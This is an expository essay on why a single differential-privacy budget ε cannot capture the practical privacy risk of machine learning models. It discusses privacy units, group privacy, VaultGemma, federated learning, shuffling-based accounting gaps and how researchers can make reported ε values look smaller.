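# Why one privacy budget cannot measure the practical privacy risk of every machine learning deployment

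## The privacy parameter and the values commonly given to it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Computer scientists developed it in the 2000s for statistical databases, such as a national census, and later applied it to machine learning, where the output is a trained model. A single number, usually called the privacy budget and written ε (epsilon), sets how tight the limit is. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

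Machine learning needs a limit of this kind because a model can reveal its training data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that generative models can memorise and reproduce details of that data. Removing names beforehand does not solve the problem. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes two well-known failures: ZIP code, birth date and sex were together enough to single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census, and researchers matched "anonymous" Netflix film ratings to public profiles on another film site.

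Publishing only totals does not protect privacy either. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) describes an experiment in which the US Census Bureau attacked its own summary tables from 2010. Using only those tables, the Bureau reconstructed a record for each of the 308,745,538 people in the census. It then linked the records to a commercial dataset and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

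### The definition

Picture a table of hospital admissions with one row per patient, and a computation that reads the table and returns something: an average bill, say, or the weights of a neural network. Two tables are neighbours if they are identical except that one has a single extra row. Differential privacy requires the computation to involve some randomness, so that each table can lead to many outputs with different probabilities, and it requires those probabilities to be close for neighbouring tables. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide by Google researchers, give the standard form. A randomised computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

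P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. One person's row can then multiply or divide the probability of any output by at most e^ε, because either table can be D. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. The factor grows exponentially with ε, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to about 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and 22,026 at ε = 10.

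The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small amount of slack added to the limit set by ε. It has to be small because, at worst, the definition allows a computation that, for each record, has probability δ of emitting an output that could only have come from a dataset containing that record. With n records, such a computation would expose δn people on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below 1/n, and Ponomareva and colleagues suggest 1/n^1.1 as an example. The methods people actually use to train models do not fail this catastrophically, because a somewhat looser limit still holds when their ε limit breaks.

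A "row" can be one patient, one hospital visit, a few lines of text, or everything one person ever contributed. This choice, called the privacy unit, changes what any value of ε means.

The definition also does not hide facts about whole populations. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then considers every smoker a higher risk, including those who were not in the study. Dwork and colleagues explain that, by design, differential privacy does not count this as a breach. It limits the extra information about a smoker that comes from that smoker's own data.

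The definition is useful in practice partly because it composes. If someone runs several differentially private computations on the same data, the combined result is still differentially private, and in the simplest accounting the ε values add up. The word "budget" comes from this addition. An organisation with a budget of 2 can run two analyses at ε = 1 each, or one at ε = 1 and two at ε = 0.5, and should then retire the dataset. Finer analysis shows that the total often grows more slowly than the sum, roughly with the square root of the number of computations.

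The other property is resistance to post-processing. Further calculations on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. A company that releases a differentially private model can therefore let strangers query it indefinitely without using more of the budget. Older methods such as k-anonymity lack these properties. k-anonymity makes a table less detailed until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others, but Cyffers points out that applying it twice to the same dataset can make people identifiable again.

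### How DP-SGD trains a model

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that alters the model's error on that batch fastest. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch. Every example influences the model through its gradients, and ordinary training does not limit that influence.

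One could train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, rejected that route. In general nobody has a tight description of how the final parameters depend on one example, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, works inside the training loop instead:

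1. Sample a batch. Each of the N examples enters it independently with the same probability, q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clip it: if its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. Move the parameters against this noisy average gradient, then repeat the whole procedure for T steps.
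5. Account for the total privacy cost of all T steps, and report it as ε at a chosen δ.

Clipping limits each example's contribution to a step to a maximum size C, and the added noise is large enough relative to C to mask that contribution. Because the noise scales with C, the final ε depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability q and the number of steps T, but not on C. As a very rough rule, when the noise is ample, ε grows in proportion to q√T/σ. Sampling lowers ε because any given example is left out of most steps, and an observer cannot tell which ones.

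The reported ε depends on the accounting method used in step 5. Abadi and colleagues worked through a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general composition theorem of the time gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their own technique, the moments accountant, tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail and gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run. Any reported ε is therefore a proven upper bound, and the true value may be lower.

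The real ε may also be higher than the reported one if the code does not match the proof's assumptions. Most software shuffles the data and works through it in fixed batches, while the common accounting formulas assume the independent sampling of step 1. Ponomareva and colleagues write in their 2025 guide that the real ε can be up to four times the reported one when developers overlook this mismatch.

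This noise reduces accuracy. Cyffers puts the best ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, at around 90%, against 39.2% for a fully private model at ε = 8. Private language models exist at ε = 2, but Cyffers says they tend to be about five years behind ordinary ones. More data, more computing power and a larger ε all narrow the gap, and raising ε takes the fewest resources.

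### What an attacker could learn at a given ε

Privacy researchers test models against several kinds of attack. Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a known record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker already has most of a person's data and tries to fill in a missing fact, such as an income or a test result. A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover the content of a training record, exactly or approximately, such as a paragraph of private text from a language model.

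Membership inference is the attack that fits the definition most closely, since neighbouring datasets differ precisely in whether one record is there. It also yields the simplest way to turn ε into a probability. Give the attacker every record except the target's, and suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the target is in or out. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio between the probabilities of that model with and without the target. Under pure differential privacy this ratio is at most e^ε. Odds that began at 1 to 1 can therefore rise to e^ε to 1 and no further, which as a probability is

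e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same expression caps the share of correct guesses that any membership attack can achieve when a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data. A nonzero δ raises this cap by less than δ. The table gives the expression's value for several budgets, alongside the same calculation for an attacker who initially puts the probability of membership at only 10%.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest accuracy from a 50/50 start | Highest belief from a 10% suspicion |
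|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.525 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.98 | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.9997 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 99.96% |

At ε = 1, an attacker can do better than a coin toss but is still wrong at least 27% of the time. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to be wrong only about once in 3,000 guesses. By this test, a budget of 8 looks almost meaningless. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines reaches a similar conclusion about ε = 7, which can let an attacker's suspicion rise from 10% to more than 99%.

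The cap can also be reached, at least in simple cases. Survey researchers have used randomised response since 1965. Each person privately flips coins to decide whether to answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully. In the classic two-coin version, the recorded answer is true 75% of the time, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Anyone who takes a recorded answer at face value is therefore right 75% of the time, which is the most the formula allows for that ε.

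But the formula gives a ceiling for a very well-informed attacker choosing between two possible answers. Cyffers shows how the number of answers matters by extending randomised response to a survey about people's favourite emoji, of which there are 3,790. At ε = ln 3, the survey returns a wrong answer 99.92% of the time. For it to return the true answer 75% of the time, as in the yes-or-no survey, ε has to rise to about 9.3. So a budget that reveals almost everything about a yes-or-no secret still leaves real doubt about a secret with thousands of possible values. An attacker's chance of success depends on both ε and the baseline success, which is the chance of success without the model. Even for membership, accuracy starting from even odds is only one point on a trade-off curve between false alarms and missed members.

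### How the usual values arose

The inventors of differential privacy left the choice of ε to policy rather than deriving a correct value. Their setting also differed considerably from deep learning. Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, recall that when the work began in 2002, the main scenario in mind was a statistical database held by a trusted curator. Releasing an average over a large population needs little noise, so small budgets were workable. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) traces the rule of thumb ε ≤ 1 to a 2011 recommendation by Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors, and treats it as the range where practical protection stays reasonably close to the theory.

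Dwork and colleagues later set out the policy view more fully, calling the choice of ε a "significant social choice" because some data are more sensitive than others and some uses more valuable. A society might accept weaker protection in the search for a cancer cure, for example, or where contracts and laws already restrain the people who see the results. On this view, there is no reason to expect a single correct value of ε.

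Lee and Clifton (2011) point out in *How Much Is Enough?* that the same ε can carry different risks even when the attacker and the secret stay the same. In their example, a school publishes a noisy average over the three of its four students who have never been on academic probation. The attacker knows all four students' figures and wants to work out which student was left out. Before the release, each student has a 25% chance of being that one.

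| Student | School year | Days absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chris | 1 | 1 |
| Kelly | 2 | 2 |
| Pat | 3 | 3 |
| Terry (on probation) | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the school uses ε = 2 and the noisy answer is 2.2013. If the question was about average days absent, the attacker's correct belief that Terry is missing rises to 0.618. If it was about average school year, that belief reaches only 0.339, lower than the roughly 0.40 for the wrong student, Pat. The difference comes from Terry's ten absences. Any group of three that includes Terry averages more than 4 days absent, while the true group averages 2, so an answer near 2 clearly suggests that Terry is missing. The four possible averages for school year are close together, so the noise makes them hard to tell apart.

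Lee and Clifton then turned the question round and asked which ε would keep the attacker's belief below one third. They derived an upper bound on that belief,

1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−εΔv/Δf))

where n is the number of possible answers, Δf is the largest change that one person can make to the statistic, and Δv is the widest gap between the values that the attacker is trying to tell apart. With two possible answers and Δv equal to Δf, this is the membership limit again. For the average number of absences, the bound requires ε below about 0.38. For the median of the same column, a more exact version of the calculation permits ε up to about 2.77, some seven times as much, for the same protection of the same students. OpenMined's *Choosing Epsilon for Differential Privacy* later reproduced the calculations in code and found nothing wrong beyond one misprinted number.

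Lee and Clifton's four-student example is a valid counterexample to the idea that ε measures risk by itself, although it uses a toy dataset and hardly any real attacker knows everything except who is missing. They call ε a relative measure because it bounds how much the attacker gains, while what the attacker knows afterwards also depends on the data and the query. Their method requires the data holder to know the full range of possible records and every query in advance, which is a problem for a public model because it receives queries that nobody has listed.

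Three years later, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, found that published experiments used values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often with no explanation. They proposed relating ε to harm by expressing the harm in money. Someone deciding whether to join a study might worry about a bad event that could follow, such as a higher insurance premium. If participation can affect the event only through the published result, the event's probability is the sum, over all possible results, of the chance of each result times the chance of the event given that result. Joining raises the chance of each result by at most a factor of e^ε, so it raises the probability of the event by at most the same factor.

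The effect of that factor depends on how likely the event was to begin with. At ε = 1, a one-in-a-million chance could rise to at most 2.7 in a million, which few people would worry about, but a one-in-five chance could rise to 54%.

Costs follow the same rule. If a person expects a loss of E without joining a study, then joining adds at most (e^ε − 1)E, and a rational participant would want that much in compensation. For an expected loss of $100, the compensation is about $10.50 at ε = 0.1 and $172 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is roughly $298,000, which mostly shows that the bound is no longer useful for estimating the real loss. The workable values of ε are those that let the researcher reach a target accuracy while keeping total compensation within a fixed budget. A private study can be cheaper than an ordinary one because, although it needs more people to outweigh the noise, each of them runs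 less risk and should ask for less compensation.

The model requires participants to estimate how much they would expect to lose from specific events even if they stayed out, which is hard to do. Hsu and colleagues admit that deciding which events to count is not purely technical, and suggest that the law might have to settle it. Few people whose records end up in a training set ever get to name a price. Hsu and colleagues' explanation of why ε is hard to set has held up better than their model. They argue that ε "rolls up into a single parameter a fairly complex scenario", in which the parties on each side want different things.

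Between July and October 2016, Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven organisations to find out how working engineers chose the privacy parameter. These were all the organisations the researchers knew to be using differential privacy at the time. Three were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

The interviewees did not agree on values for ε or on how to choose them. One was considering 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Another had an overall budget of 0.1 and described it as arbitrary. Some teams ran simulations and picked an ε that kept the results useful enough for the product. Others started from an earlier deployment and looked for the ε that would match its usefulness. One team started by asking how likely it was that someone could identify a person from repeated reports, and what ε would prevent that. This was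 the only approach in the study that put privacy ahead of usefulness, and the team found that its results were still more accurate than it needed.

The sample of seven organisations in 2016 is small and early, and the study is more about data collection than training large models. But Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2019 that newer adopters seemed to be struggling with the same questions, and proposed a public registry of epsilons so that organisations could learn from one another.

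They also made an argument about large values that matters more for machine learning than the interviews do. In their phrase, small epsilons are all alike, while each large one is large in its own way. When ε is small, an observer can hardly tell whether a person was in the data at all, and every other protection follows from that, whatever the algorithm. When ε is large, that reasoning no longer applies. They compare two ways to find out how many people in a database floss their teeth. One publishes everybody's name and flossing habits, and the other publishes only the exact total. Both have an infinite ε because neither adds noise, but the first is clearly more intrusive. One can easily build noisy versions of the two that share the same very large but finite ε. Past some point, then, ε no longer ranks systems by how much they expose.

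### The three tiers

Developers still needed a target. Abadi and colleagues had described a "single-digit" budget as modest in 2016, and by 2023 an upper limit of about 10 was common in research on private training. In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues set out this practice as three tiers, assuming that the guarantee covers all of one user's data. They call the formal guarantee strong up to ε = 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak or absent above 10. In the last tier, they say a developer should provide other evidence, such as the results of test attacks, before releasing the model.

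The tier up to ε = 1 is based on the definition of differential privacy. An attacker who knows everything else and starts from even odds still cannot guess correctly more than 73% of the time, and no future discovery can change that. The tier up to ε = 10 is based mainly on custom. The guide describes it as a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal" and calls values around 10 a sweet spot where complex models keep acceptable accuracy. That finding concerns only accuracy and would hold even if ε = 10 gave no privacy protection.

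The precedents behind the middle tier are also thinner than one might expect. Facebook had used ε = 2 for mobility statistics, Apple between 2 and 16 for data from its devices, and the Census Bureau 12.2 for a demonstration release, but all of these were statistics and not trained models. For a model trained on private data, the 2023 guide knew of a single launch with a public guarantee, the Spanish next-word predictor in Google's Gboard keyboard, at ε = 8.9. (About twenty more Gboard models followed.)

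Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 10 allows one example to change the probability of an outcome 22,026-fold, and that such a guarantee "might seem dubious". In its defence, they point out that the accounting for DP-SGD assumes the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, whereas companies usually release only the last. Better proofs may therefore lower the calculated ε. That is plausible, since the moments accountant tightened earlier bounds, but it depends on future proofs.

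Their other defence is that, in experiments, training with differential privacy has weakened real attacks even at budgets far beyond 10. In one test on large language models, ε = 320 cut the success of training-data extraction fifteenfold. However, the attackers in such tests try to recover whole records from limited knowledge, which is much harder than answering the yes-or-no question behind the definition. When researchers built attackers that matched the definition's assumptions, those attackers came close to the theoretical limit. Whether ε = 8 is reasonable therefore depends on the attacker, which the tiers do not specify.

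In the 2025 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues kept the same boundaries but used stronger wording. They now call the guarantee on its own "vacuous" when ε is above 10, and they strongly encourage testing by attack in the middle tier too. The mathematics has no threshold at 10. The factor e^ε rises from about 19,900 at ε = 9.9 to 24,300 at ε = 10.1, and no new kind of attack becomes possible between those values.

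Desfontaines guesses that ten experts would give ten different answers about the right ε, but still prefers a large finite budget to none, because organisations that give up on differential privacy seldom withhold the data. They mostly use improvised anonymisation, which has no provable limit on privacy loss. Cyffers goes further and denies that ε is the problem, arguing that privacy risk is hard to judge in context and that any honest measure of it would face the same difficulty. Similarly, the field still uses accuracy to evaluate classifiers, even though nobody can say how much accuracy a classifier needs without knowing its application.

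That is a good defence of differential privacy, but it also means that ε has to be interpreted alongside other facts. The parameter limits how much an output can change what anyone believes about a person. It doesn't measure how likely a harm was to begin with or how bad it would be. A model trained on a streaming service's customers and a model trained on an HIV clinic's patients can both have ε = 1. In either case, an attacker who starts from even odds can become at most 73% sure that a given person is in the data. With the clinic's model, the attacker would then be equally sure that the person has HIV.

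## Checking what the number covers

Two models can have the same ε and protect different things, because ε is always a limit per unit of something. Desfontaines illustrates this with an invented team that trains a model on hospital stays and wants to publish it. The model has ε = 2 per diagnosis, ε = 7 per hospital visit, and ε = 21 per person, and all three figures are correct for the same noise. If another hospital publishes a model with ε = 7 per person, its patients have the stronger guarantee, even though the first team could truthfully advertise ε = 2.

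The per-person figure is itself a worst case. In the example, 75% of people made a single visit, so ε = 7 covers all of their data. Another 15% made two visits, so their ε is 14.

### From one record to a whole person

Anyone who knows how many records a person contributed can convert a guarantee per record into one for that person. Removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing k records one at a time changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). Under this rule, called group privacy, a person with k records has a budget of kε.

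A guarantee of ε = 2 per record therefore weakens to ε = 100 for someone with 50 records. The largest permitted change in probability rises from a factor of 7.4 to about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which would not hinder any attacker. The slack δ also grows. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the general rule, which multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), where k is the number of records per person. In this example the multiplier is about 4 × 10⁴², which pushes any ordinary δ far above 1 and makes the guarantee meaningless. Tighter group bounds exist for DP-SGD, so the real leakage may be much smaller than the general rule's bound.

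Real datasets are very uneven in this respect. Chua and colleagues trained on about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had written 2 of them, the average was 13.2, and one sender had written 5,049. An ε of 2 per email would treat these people quite differently:

| Emails from one sender | ε for that sender | Highest accuracy from a 50/50 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
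| 2 (the median) | 4 | 98% |
| 50 | 100 | practically 100% |
| 5,049 (the maximum) | 10,098 | practically 100% |

So the people with the most text in the dataset get the weakest guarantee.

The definition of neighbouring datasets also matters, though less. Most accounting for DP-SGD compares a dataset with and without one record, but some researchers instead compare two datasets in which one record has been replaced. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a system with ε = 1 under the first definition can have an ε of up to 2 under the second. Ponomareva and colleagues treat a replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε.

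### VaultGemma's ε of 2

VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in 2025. It was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 750 English words.

Google's pipeline packs text into sequences of fixed length, so a long article spreads over several sequences and a few short notes can share one. The pipeline also draws documents from better sources more often, up to seven times each, although most sources stay below three. According to the technical report, repeated sequences count as separate units. If a short document appears seven times, each time in its own sequence, group privacy gives it ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For an author whose work fills 13 or more sequences,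 the general group privacy rule pushes δ past 1, which leaves no provable guarantee without a finer analysis.

Even the original δ is a little high. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is about 1/n, where n is the number of sequences. The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n.

The protection VaultGemma guarantees a person therefore depends on how often their information occurs in the training data. If a private fact appears in a single sequence, an attacker who starts from even odds cannot become more than 88% sure that the sequence was in the data. If somebody's home address appears on hundreds of web pages, VaultGemma guarantees very little protection for it. The three tiers described earlier assume that ε covers all of one user's data, so VaultGemma's per-sequence ε of 2 can't simply go into the tier for values between 1 and 10.

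Google also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with small changes. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. This is good evidence about copying, but weaker evidence about facts that many pages express in different words, since a model could reveal such a fact without reproducing 50 tokens of training text.

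Attackers can also pool evidence from many documents. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (2026) considers a news organisation that wants to know whether its articles helped train an update to a language model. The organisation can't see the training data, but it can measure how well the updated model predicts its articles, even ones the developer didn't use. Researchers call this kind of test user inference. A per-sequence guarantee limits how much evidence each article contributes, but the limit on the total rises with the number of articles the developer used.

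The sequence can still be an honest choice of privacy unit. To protect each person as a unit, a developer has to know which text belongs to whom, and pages collected from the web rarely include that information.

### Training that protects a person

If the developer knows who wrote each record, the change to DP-SGD is small. The algorithm samples people instead of records, averages the gradients from each person's records, clips that average and adds noise. Someone with 5,000 emails has the same maximum influence as someone with two. A simpler alternative is to keep at most k records per person and add enough noise to mask the combined influence of all k.

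Both methods reduce accuracy. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of the GPT-2 language model on the Enron emails and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With at most ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy noise, 28.5 at ε = 8 per sender and 35.2 at ε = 1. The model is small and old, so the exact figures won't apply to current ones.

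Interest in person-level training has continued. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that sampling single examples leaves correlated data from the same user exposed. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) makes the same point about conversations, where protecting one item can still leave a pattern that runs through all of them exposed. It then examines how many users a developer needs to learn such patterns accurately under each kind of guarantee. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private emails only to decide how to weight several public datasets. Its user-level version averages and clips the gradient for each Enron user and limits how many emails any user supplies to one update.

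Google has put a guarantee close to person level into a product. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes language models for the Gboard keyboard, trained with the device as the privacy unit. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of VaultGemma, which has a smaller privacy unit.

A device or an account is still only a proxy for a person. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that someone with two accounts has an effective ε of about 2 if the system offers ε = 1 per account, and that some people share an account. They consider true person-level privacy essentially unattainable because it would require perfect labels connecting every example to every person it concerns.

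Email shows how hard that labelling is. Suppose Alice writes to Bob that she hopes his recovery from surgery is going well. If the developer assigns each email only to its sender, this one belongs to Alice, and Bob's guarantee doesn't cover it. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) assigns every email to its sender and all its recipients. Under its guarantee, the trained model would be nearly the same even if every email Bob sent or received had contained different text. This formally protects the content of the messages but not the pattern of who wrote to whom.

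One email can involve several people, so dropping one of Bob's emails can also drop one of Alice's. Finding the largest set of emails in which nobody appears more than k times is computationally intractable in general. Ganesh and colleagues used a simple method that goes through the examples, starting with those that involve the fewest people, and keeps each one that doesn't put anyone over the limit. On a collection of research abstracts, with the authors as users, it kept about 98.7% as many examples as the best solution. But with a limit of two abstracts per author, even the best solution kept only about a fifth of the collection. The selection also favoured papers with few authors, and this bias hurt the model about as much as dividing ε by at least 1.4 would have.

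### Relatives and other correlated records

Sometimes the records of several people contain the same secret. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members each discuss one relative's medical condition in their own messages. A perfect per-person guarantee covers what the patient wrote, but the other family members' messages would still reveal the condition.

The earlier calculation, in which ε = 1 limited an attacker to 73% certainty, assumed that only one row differs between the two possibilities. Here the attacker wants to know whether the patient is ill, which might affect the messages of, say, five people. By group privacy, the odds can then rise by a factor of e⁵ instead of e, so an attacker who starts from even odds could become 99.3% sure. This extreme case requires all five rows to depend fully on whether the patient is ill, and weaker correlations generally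 reveal less.

The guarantee still holds, because it limits only what the patient's own messages add. But ε is commonly read as a limit on everything anyone can learn about a person from the model, and that reading is wrong. A family secret falls between a fact about a whole population, such as the link between smoking and cancer, and a fact in one person's file. Its protection weakens gradually as more people's records contain it.

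### Who sees the data before the noise

In federated learning, many devices train one model together while their owners' data stay on the devices. Each device computes a gradient and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. Suppose each of n participants clips their gradient and adds independent Gaussian noise before sending it. The server sees each noisy gradient separately, and a participant's guarantee against it is ε. Everyone else sees only the combined result. Adding the n noises makes the total noise √n times as large, while one person's contribution stays the same size, so the guarantee against outsiders is about ε/√n.

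With 10,000 participants and ε = 8 on each message, the central ε is about 0.08. An outsider starting from even odds can guess whether someone took part with at most 52% accuracy. The company that runs the server could reach up to 99.97% on an equivalent guess about a participant's message. Both figures describe the same training. Cyffers therefore warns against dismissing a local guarantee because its ε looks large beside a central one, at least where both systems protect the server equally well. A trusted server has advantages that can justify a central design, such as being able to discard outliers. But if the server adds the noise after receiving exact gradients, participants have no differential privacy against the server.

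Daly and colleagues try to achieve a central-model privacy budget without asking people to trust Google. In the company's older system, phones sent gradients through a protocol meant to hide individual contributions. A determined owner could inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what ran on the server. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, and a key service running in protected hardware releases the decryption keys only to programs listed in a public log that outsiders can inspect. The company can see which uploads a program uses in each round, but not their contents.

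This extends the central ε guarantee to cover what the company can learn, as long as the hardware keeps users' data confidential. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. Keyboard users therefore rely on both a mathematical guarantee about the model and an engineering claim that the machines are secure, but ε describes only the mathematical guarantee.

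### Labels, public data and daily budgets

A developer can also lower ε by applying it to less of each person's information. Label differential privacy protects only the label, which is the value a model learns to predict, such as a person's income or whether they clicked on an advertisement. Everything else about them is treated as public. With an ε of 1 for the label, an attacker could still recover someone's age, neighbourhood and medical history without breaking the guarantee.

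Cyffers objects that an accurate model undermines the assumption behind this arrangement. If health measurements predict a disease well, they reveal a good deal about who has it, so they can hardly count as harmless. The objection is convincing for medical records, but less so where an attacker already has the other columns, for example if they come from a published register and only the answer to one survey question is secret. In that case, a label guarantee fairly describes what remains to protect, provided that the developer presents it as covering only the label.

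Public pretraining raises a similar problem for language models. A developer trains a large model on web text in the ordinary way, then applies differential privacy only while fine-tuning it on private data. The reported ε covers only the fine-tuning data. If a person's record is in both datasets, the ordinary training puts no finite limit on what the model reveals about it, however small the ε for fine-tuning is. Cyffers argues that the privacy accounting should include these duplicated records. The VaultGemma team makes a similar case for private pretraining, because a model may have memorised personal details before private fine-tuning begins, and anyone can probe an open model for them.

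Overlap between the public and private data also inflates accuracy. Cyffers cites experiments that pretrain on the image collections CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and then fine-tune "privately" on CIFAR-10, a similar collection of small photographs. High accuracy at a small ε partly reflects what the model had already learned about the private task from the public images. A hospital whose notes look nothing like the public web should expect a worse result at the same budget. When the two datasets are separate, private fine-tuning gives the people in the second one exactly the guarantee specified by its ε.

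Time is another way to divide the data. Cyffers recalls that Apple's first deployment of differential privacy advertised a budget of 1 but allowed a total of 16 per day. By simple addition, that comes to 112 in a week and 5,840 in a year. A fact that appears in a user's data on only one day is covered by a budget of 16, which is already weak, while the budget for a habit that appears every day keeps growing with the total. Apple's daily 16 and a 16 for everything a person ever contributes are therefore very different guarantees, even though lists of deployments may put them side by side.

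### Shuffled training with the wrong accounting

The choices so far change what ε refers to. Developers can also report an ε that is too low for the training they ran. In the mismatch mentioned earlier, they shuffle the data but report the ε for independent (Poisson) sampling. They avoid Poisson sampling because its batches vary in size, which is awkward for modern hardware.

In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) calculated how much ε can differ between Poisson sampling and shuffling when the noise is the same. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with noise multiplier σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling but above 10.99 under shuffling, which is barely better than not shuffling at all. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

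Shuffling can leak more than random sampling, partly because it uses every record exactly once. With random sampling, if a record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering each of 10,000 batches, there is a 37% chance that training never uses it, and an attacker can't rule that out. Shuffling's fixed batches also leak information, because the results from batches without the target record can help an attacker work out which batch contains it.

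Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps over several passes through the data, and developed a practical way to do Poisson sampling at scale. VaultGemma uses a version of this method, so the model's ε does not depend on this mismatch. But in August 2026, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* observed that many large implementations still favour shuffling for efficiency.

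Those calculations concern a worst case, and attacks on trained networks have had more mixed results. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) ran privacy audits, which attack a training procedure repeatedly to find a lower bound on its leakage. For a small image classifier with a reported ε of 1, they measured a leakage of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, they could show only that it was at least 0.96, which is consistent with the reported value. Across their audits of ordinary shuffling, the measured leakage was at most about four times the reported ε. The gap was larger when the batches were formed first and only their order was shuffled, with a leakage of at least 1 for a reported ε of 0.1.

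Annamalai and colleagues note that they could often detect a gap only with small batches and strong attackers. The practical danger may be slight for a model trained with large batches. But the reported ε is supposed to be a proven limit against every attacker, and a developer who shuffles the data has not proved that limit.

### When a narrower guarantee is reasonable

Cyffers attributes many of these practices to researchers competing to report a small ε. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Cyffers compares this to the unemployment figure. After it became politically important, some of its falls came from new ways of counting that left out some unemployed people. Similarly, a researcher can lower ε by trusting the server, protecting only labels or moving data into a public stage, without making anybody safer. Reviewers add to the pressure when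 they reject papers for having a large ε.

Cyffers argues from chosen examples and doesn't measure how common the practice is. But the examples show that each of these changes can reduce ε by a large factor without reducing accuracy, which is a strong incentive to make them. Cyffers defends ε as a common measure, but concludes that the choice of neighbouring datasets and of what counts as an output deserves more scrutiny than the exact value of ε.

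But better accounting can be a real improvement. The moments accountant gave a lower ε for the same records and the same attacker. Daly and colleagues also made a real improvement by collecting all the uploads before training, which let them spread each device's participation evenly. Over 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the old system. As a result, they needed a noise multiplier of only 5.16, whereas the old system would have needed 9.54 for the same budget.

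In a live test, Daly and colleagues matched the typing performance of the existing keyboard model with a privacy budget one-third the size. They measured the budget in zCDP, which grows roughly with the square of ε, so the equivalent reduction in ε is a factor of about 1.8 (at δ = 10⁻¹⁰). This is still an improvement for the same people and the same data.

A narrower unit can also be right for a particular concern. Ponomareva and colleagues accept units such as one user's data from one month for some applications, especially if the developer also tests the model with realistic attacks, but they recommend protecting whole users wherever possible. Larger units are sometimes appropriate too. For example, a group of hospitals might want a guarantee that hides each hospital's entire contribution. But private fine-tuning of a large language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units,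 and few projects can recruit that many hospitals.

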